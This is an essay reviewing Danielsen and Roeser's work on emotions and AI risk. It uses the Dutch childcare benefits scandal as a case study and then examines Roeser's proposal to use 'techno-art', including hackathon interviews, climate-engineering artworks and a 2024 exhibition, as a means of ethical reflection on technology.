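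In the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to People and Law"), a second committee found that the benefits office introduced the risk model eight years after the law and used it from 2013 to 2019. On 21 April 2013, a television programme reported on benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria. Four days later, under pressure from politicians and the media, senior officials decided to speed up work on the model. Staff developed, tested and began using it between 27 and 30 April.

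The consultancy Deloitte had helped to design the model to find applications likely to contain errors. The tax office used it to fight fraud, although it could not distinguish fraud from mistakes. Staff chose the indicators from their own experience, and nobody tested beforehand whether they predicted anything. Danielsen and Roeser criticise the tax office for judging individuals by correlations in past data. That criticism applies, but some of the model's assumptions were not based even on correlations.

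The model gave each application a risk score, which influenced whom the office checked. Officials examined the high-scoring applications by hand and applied the rule that cost parents their money. The model and the rule made each other's effects worse, because a high score led to a check, and under the all-or-nothing approach a check that found a small error could cost a family everything it had received.

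The nationality data were also more complicated than Danielsen and Roeser suggest. The model used whether an applicant was Dutch, not whether a Dutch applicant had a second nationality. The office held records of second nationality in its payment system, and officials could see them when reviewing an application by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found both practices unlawful and called the model's use of nationality discriminatory. It imposed a fine of €2.75 million in 2021. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes the data protection authority's chairman, who described the case as an algorithm violating the right to non-discrimination.

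Poverty also mattered a great deal. The office separately checked anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year in benefits, which in practice selected people on the lowest incomes. In the group at the top of that selection, 82.3 per cent had a household income below €20,000, against 7.3 per cent of other applicants. About 21 per cent did not have Dutch nationality, against 4.5 per cent of the others. A state secretary told parliament that part of the pattern arose because poorer families receive larger benefits, but that bias could not be ruled out. Danielsen and Roeser concentrate on racism and say little about poverty.

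The blacklist, which was yet another system, contained 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The committee of the Tweede Kamer found in 2024 that officials did not routinely verify the suspicions they entered in it. A person could therefore be on the list without having made any mistake.

### How many parents, and what has happened since

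The number of people on the blacklist (270,000) and the number whose second nationality the tax office recorded are not counts of the scandal's victims. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) put the second number at over 1.4 million in May 2018. The 2024 committee cites a tax office figure of 110,000 for January 2020, of whom only 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit.

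Danielsen and Roeser write of thousands of families, which is correct but cautious. According to a letter on the state's publication site, Officiële Bekendmakingen, more than 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government had assessed them all by the end of 2025. Each parent it recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, with an average of €40,400. The government told the senate that the total was just over €1.7 billion (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Dividing the total by the average gives roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

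Some of the recognised parents may not have been victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary accepted that parliament was right to ask about possible overcompensation. Even if NRC's sources are correct, more than 20,000 recognised parents remain, as well as their partners and children.

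In 2025, Danielsen and Roeser wrote that there was "still no solution in sight". Since then the government has largely finished paying basic compensation, but not compensation for further damage. The foundation that handles many of those claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The state may also owe money to the children. In their parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) cite a November 2026 judgment in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

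### Would compassion have prevented it?

Danielsen and Roeser use the scandal to support their claim that people need emotions to assess the risks of AI. They return to Roeser's criticism that formal methods of risk assessment depend on moral choices, and add that a different choice can reverse the result. Compassion helps people consider a policy from the position of its possible victims. They argue that in the benefits case, compassion could have alerted officials to the injustice and to how vulnerable the families were.

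An obvious objection is that the officials were human beings with needs and emotions of their own. Emotion even helped produce the model, since staff rushed it into use after a public outcry about Bulgarian fraudsters. Danielsen and Roeser anticipate part of this objection, saying that compassion and respect for everyone's dignity must counteract racist and xenophobic feelings. They rely on Roeser's idea of emotional deliberation, in which people reflect critically on their emotions. But politicians who were indignant about fraud also believed they were defending fairness. They needed to know how the rules were affecting parents who had only made mistakes in order to see that their indignation had gone too far.

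Some people saw that something was wrong, but it made little difference. Judges in Rotterdam repeatedly departed from the all-or-nothing approach, perhaps out of compassion or a sense of legal proportion. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, overturned their decisions every time. The Council abandoned the approach in October 2019 without any change in the law, which the 2024 committee took as proof that judges had always had room to be more lenient. In 2017 a legal specialist at the benefits office wrote to its managers about a group of parents whose benefits the office had stopped, but the managers did not change their fraud policy.

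An internal memo from August 2009 is harder to interpret. It described unrest among staff who sensed that something was wrong in certain cases but had to follow their instructions. They may have felt sorry for honest parents. But a team investigating fraud wrote the memo, so the staff may equally have suspected applicants they had to keep paying. Roeser has argued that a feeling that something is wrong does not help much until someone finds out what it is about.

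The model explains much of the discrimination, but most of the financial ruin came from the all-or-nothing rule, which no AI system had judged to be fair. If the office had chosen files at random but kept the rule, it would have discriminated less but still ruined families over small errors. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents really owed, most of the financial disasters would not have happened. Migrants and poor single mothers would still have faced more checks than other people, which is an injustice in itself.

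The scandal therefore offers some support for the claim about people, but little for the claim that machines judge badly because they have no emotions. The members of the 2020 committee wrote that they felt first astonishment and finally "deep indignation" as they realised that parents had never stood a chance. They came to feel this by studying documents and questioning witnesses, which is close to what Roeser recommends. If ministers in 2005 had pictured a family losing everything over a missing signature, they might have accepted the hardship clause. But the Council of State had recommended the clause without any recorded appeal to emotion. Once the law was in force, even compassionate officials needed permission to act on what they felt.

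### Human control and existential risk

Danielsen and Roeser want strict requirements for governments and businesses that develop or use AI. Like many other ethicists, they call for transparent systems and for a "human in the loop", so that people keep meaningful control. They add that this human perspective should explicitly include compassion, care and a feeling of responsibility for those affected. They think automated decision-making should at most be a tool within human deliberation.

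Officials at the benefits office reviewed the files that the model selected, but this did not protect the parents. This supports Danielsen and Roeser's view that human involvement is not enough unless the people involved pay attention to those affected. Danielsen and Roeser also call for employees with the integrity and courage to resist unethical orders, but officials who need courage to correct an obvious injustice are working under bad rules. The case suggests that reviewers also need the authority to make exceptions and that parents need someone who will answer them, which this call only touches on. Both needs are good reasons to keep people in charge even if an AI system could judge such cases well.

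Danielsen and Roeser write only briefly about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In their introduction they note that leading developers and philosophers have warned of it, citing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, and that some people have proposed a moratorium. They also cite critics who think these warnings add to the hype about AI and distract from more urgent problems such as bias, unfairness and environmental damage. They do not say who is right, although they spend most of the paper on the kinds of harm that concern the critics. Their only reason for discussing systems that might seek power is to answer the question about needs.

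In *The Emotional Risk Posed by AI (Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace)*, Danielsen (2023) describes "emotional risk", such as the loss of care and of meaning, as a neglected category of existential risk. Roeser did not co-author that paper, and the two do not take this position in their joint work.

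## Interviews, artworks and an exhibition as ethical reflection

Roeser's main remedy for a biased emotion is to check it against other emotions, but this may fail in a group whose members share the same prejudice. She thinks art can help. In *How Art Can Contribute to Ethical Reflection on Risky Technologies*, Roeser (2016) calls art that engages with risky technologies "techno-art". She argues that because such art appeals to emotions and imagination, it can make an abstract problem concrete, show how a technology might develop, and help people see beyond their own point of view.

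In *Ethical trilemmas*, an interview with Waag, the Amsterdam institute for art and technology, Roeser recalls having an "enormous brainwave" when she discovered artists who work with new technologies. She wanted to know how their work could contribute to critical thinking about the moral side of those technologies, because art often affects people emotionally.

Roeser had worked out most of her answer before ESDiT began. In July 2022 Jeroen Hopster interviewed her for the programme's podcast episode *Sabine Roeser on "Technological Risk, Emotions and Art"*. The episode notes recommend two of her works that predate the programme, her 2018 book and a paper on climate engineering that appeared online in November 2019.

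### How art is supposed to help

In *Passion for the Art of Morally Responsible Technology Development*, Roeser and Steinert (2019) define techno-art as visual art and literature that reflect on technologies, including their promise and risks. A techno-artist must intend, more or less explicitly, to make the audience think critically about technology. Using a new medium such as video does not in itself make someone a techno-artist. By this definition, *Frankenstein* and *Brave New World* are techno-art.

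One of Roeser and Steinert's examples is Patricia Piccinini's sculptures of human-animal hybrids, which many people find both cute and disgusting. They suggest that the disgust could be a sign that the moral status of such creatures is unclear. But they think viewers also have to examine this feeling and ask which moral issue it points to. A moderator would put much the same question to a frightened or angry participant in emotional deliberation, but here the viewers have to ask it themselves.

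Roeser and Steinert therefore say that art works only on people who are willing to make an effort. They also discuss a psychological theory that joy and interest open people's minds while negative emotions close them. If that were true of art, much of the most disturbing techno-art would be counterproductive. They find it plausible that anger, disgust and puzzlement can also prompt reflection, but leave the question to future research.

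### Interviews at a hackathon

Roeser worked with Veronica Alfano and Caroline Nevejan on a more detailed study of techno-art involving brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain activity into commands for a machine. In June 2016, artists, scientists and programmers met at Waag for a three-day workshop called "Hack the Brain". Alfano interviewed participants in depth, and the three researchers discussed the interviews in light of philosophical and aesthetic theories in a 2018 publication, which names seven of the interviewees in its acknowledgements.

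Some participants thought that brain technology would threaten personal identity less than people fear, because social media already let everyone be several selves. Some also wondered whether privacy was still worth protecting. Roeser and her two colleagues disagreed, replying that people can steer technology and that a development isn't acceptable merely because it is happening.

Another participant pointed out that developers should know the consequences of a technology before they start, but can hardly discover them without starting. This is closely related to what ethicists of technology call the Collingridge dilemma, in which the harms of a technology become clear only once it is in wide use, when it is too late to regulate it effectively. Roeser and her colleagues think art can help, because an artist can try out an extreme version of a technology in a restricted setting before anyone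 sells it. One participant called art a "prosthesis for the imagination". At the hackathon, artists often pushed towards new possibilities, while scientists held back because they felt more bound by practical limits.

In a 1995 performance, the artist Stelarc connected his muscles to the internet in Luxembourg, and audiences in other European cities made him dance until he was exhausted. Roeser and her colleagues ask who would have been responsible if he had died: the audience, the technicians, the internet providers, the maker of the sensors or Stelarc himself. They compare this with a paralysed patient who communicates through a brain-computer interface, where it may be hard to tell whether the patient really consents. The performance raises much the same difficulty as the autonomous drone in the programme's introductory book, but an audience member who has just moved Stelarc's arm has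 a personal reason to think about it.

The interviews are good evidence of what people who make such work hope to achieve, but poor evidence that they achieve it. People who sign up for a three-day hackathon probably think well of this kind of art already, and the researchers report what "some" participants thought without giving numbers. One interviewee, Jennifer Kanary Nikolov, simulates psychosis with augmented reality and hopes to reduce its stigma. Visitors might instead become more afraid of people with psychosis, and only interviews with visitors could reveal that.

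### Art about climate engineering

Roeser, Taebi and Doorn (2019), in *Geoengineering the climate and ethical challenges*, apply the argument to stratospheric aerosol injection, which nobody has yet used on a large scale. It would involve spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The technology might be affordable and ready within years, but it could also cause droughts and damage the ozone layer. Roeser and colleagues also cite an estimate that stopping it could cause warming up to five times faster than the maximum rate expected if emissions simply continued.

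Climate engineering is one of the better cases for using art because many of the people at risk live far away or are not yet born. They cannot come to a public meeting and say what they fear, as residents near a chemical plant can, so those who attend have to imagine their position.

The artworks in the paper vary in how much they help ethical reflection. Boo Chapple made a playful version of a proposal to cool the Earth by covering it with a white layer, asking people to wear reflective white hats and discuss whether such technologies are desirable. The other main example is *Drifters*, a film by the Dutch duo Studio Drift, in which concrete blocks rise from a lake, move like a flock of birds and merge into a single mass. Roeser and colleagues suggest that the blocks can symbolise climate engineering, which would protect nature but also dominate it, perhaps irreversibly.

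Chapple's project is the stronger example because it introduces the technology and includes the discussion. A viewer of *Drifters* who had never heard of climate engineering would probably not think of it. Roeser and colleagues also mention the climate artist David Buckland and two works of fiction, Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and Lauren Groff's *Florida*. They think such dystopian stories can motivate readers to change how they live.

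### An audio play about vision

For AI, Danielsen and Roeser chose *The Invention and Conclusion of the Eye*, a 2017 audio play by the Norwegian artist Toril Johannessen. Its main character, a scientist called Mx, is writing a reference article about the evolution of the eye with help from a language program, Triple Star. Mx predicts that technology will one day let the brain form images without the eyes, and that everyone will then see the same thing, the world as it must be according to calculations. She looks forward to this because she considers individual viewpoints an obstacle to knowledge. But at one point, when she tries to discuss something with Triple Star, it only repeats what she said earlier.

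Danielsen and Roeser expect listeners to feel curiosity, eeriness or fear of losing something essential to being human. On their account of needs, values and emotions, listeners can learn from this fear what they value, for instance having their own point of view. Danielsen and Roeser interpret the play as a criticism of the ideal of scientific objectivity behind many hopes for AI, and connect that ideal with the benefits scandal.

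They don't make much of the repetition, but it fits their interpretation well, since Mx wants to do without other people's viewpoints and ends up hearing only her own. Still, this is their own interpretation, as they note that Johannessen has not explicitly said which technologies the play is about, and they collected no data from listeners. A listener who is going blind might find Mx's prediction hopeful. The play also can't support their claim that AI systems are insensitive to human values, since Johannessen decided what Triple Star would say. It can at most help listeners notice what they would mind losing.

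### The 2024 exhibition

ESDiT's art track exhibited such works in October 2024, during a conference that the programme held with 4TU.Ethics in Twente. According to the University of Twente's *Exhibition Rethinking Ethics*, the main show had seven artists, four of whom were philosophers using art as a complementary form of research. Four more artists showed large interactive works in another building during the conference. The guest curators were Aafke Fraaije of TU Delft, Julia Hermann of Twente and Kaush Kalidindi of Eindhoven. Roeser co-leads the art track, but the university does not name her as an organiser.

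Several works were about AI or surveillance. Špela Petrič's installation came out of her research on the automation of care. It depicts the near future through an interview with the chief researcher of a medical regulator, who explains how the regulator dealt with problems caused by AI in healthcare. In Ellen Gilbert's film *Freedom to Think*, the artist performs in make-up intended to defeat facial recognition. Christian Schwarz converted a surveillance tool into an instrument that collects sensitive information from nearby phones and turns it into sound as visitors walk past.

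Some of the philosophers made art as part of their research. Caroline Bollen's song about empathy is part of her postdoctoral work on the subject. Julia Rijssenbeek, a doctoral candidate, made the dance film *Cobalt* with a cinematographer and an AI researcher who also dances. The university describes it as a non-verbal philosophical essay on whether humans can relate differently to other beings.

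Schwarz's piece is the clearest example of what Roeser has in mind. Most people know that phones give away data, but here visitors hear their own phones doing it. The piece also raises an ethical problem, because visitors contribute whether they want to or not. A scientist who collected data this way would probably need an ethics committee's permission.

In February 2016 Roeser sat on a panel of ethicists in Berlin that discussed a work by the artist Howard Boland. He had first planned to make floating propellers from rat heart cells, but switched to his own sperm cells to avoid harming animals. Roeser, Alfano and Nevejan later wrote that the rat-cell version might have been the more compelling artwork. They considered giving artists less freedom than engineers, because the benefits of art are less clear, or more, because artworks don't enter general use, but left the question open.

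The programme's researchers have also used art to design technology. In December 2024, at an event described in the University of Twente's *Blurring the boundaries* (2024), dancers performed with a prototype wearable that they had helped to develop in a project associated with ESDiT. The device is meant to help people with diverse communication needs set boundaries with others. The audience then discussed the device with the performers and researchers. Roeser has continued to present her own argument about art, including at the PublicSpaces conference in 2025.

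### Can the art stay independent?

Roeser has worried since 2016 that art may lose its independence once people use it for public debate. She and Steinert describe this as a dilemma. Artists need freedom to examine a technology critically, but to influence its development they may have to work with the people who build it, and they might then produce attractive objects that win support for the technology. Roeser, Alfano and Nevejan point out that an artwork about nuclear energy has different connotations in a nuclear research institute than in a public space.

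William Verstraeten designed the bright orange exterior of the Dutch nuclear waste facility and made artworks for its interior. Roeser and Steinert credit him with exploring the ambiguous relationship between the facility and the surrounding nature. But the colour may also just make the building look cheerful, which would suit its operators.

Roeser and Steinert propose "artistic parallel research", in which artists work in engineers' laboratories while the technology is still being developed. They admit that an artist might gradually adopt the engineers' outlook, and suggest that ethicists could help the artist stay critical. This is sensible for an artist in a company laboratory, but it would help less at an exhibition like the one in Twente, where four of the artists were philosophers and several had close ties to the organisers' community. The risk there is that artists illustrate what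 ethicists already think, and someone from outside both groups would be better placed to notice this.

### Manipulation and effects on audiences

Art can also manipulate people, as Roeser and colleagues concede in the climate paper. Roeser and Steinert add that techno-art may reinforce biased opinions, even unintentionally. This problem is serious because Roeser counts exaggeration among art's advantages. If Sunstein is right about probability neglect, a powerful artwork about a remote risk could make people's judgement worse. Roeser can reply that art should reveal which values are at stake and leave the probabilities to science, but a frightened viewer may not separate the two.

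Roeser values art for exploring ambiguities without giving clear answers, yet she and her colleagues also hope that climate fiction will persuade readers to change their behaviour. They may be right about the climate, but the two aims are in tension because a novelist who sets out to change readers' behaviour has already decided on an answer.

As a safeguard, Roeser and colleagues propose involving several artists with complementary perspectives. This would help if the artists disagreed. Roeser and Steinert note that much techno-art seems Western, so even a large exhibition may be less varied than it appears.

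None of the works discussed here establishes whether people judge better after seeing techno-art, which is an empirical question. Roeser and Steinert cite research by Catherine Mobley and others on how environmental literature affects environmentally responsible behaviour. That research is relevant to the hope of motivating people, but readers could recycle more without becoming better at judging climate engineering. The work of Fraaije, one of the Twente curators, is closer to the question. According to TU Delft's *A. (Aafke) Fraaije MSc*, she studies how the arts may foster inclusive deliberation, and in her doctoral research she used improvisation theatre to involve a wide range of citizens in "smart city" projects.

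A direct test would randomly assign people either to see an artwork about a technology or to read a plain account of it. Researchers could then count how many moral considerations each group raised and check how accurately its members described the risks and their opponents' views. Ideally, some of the artworks would favour the technology and others would warn against it. Roeser's claim would have much better support than it has now if both kinds helped viewers to understand the other side, rather than merely persuading them of the artist's opinion.
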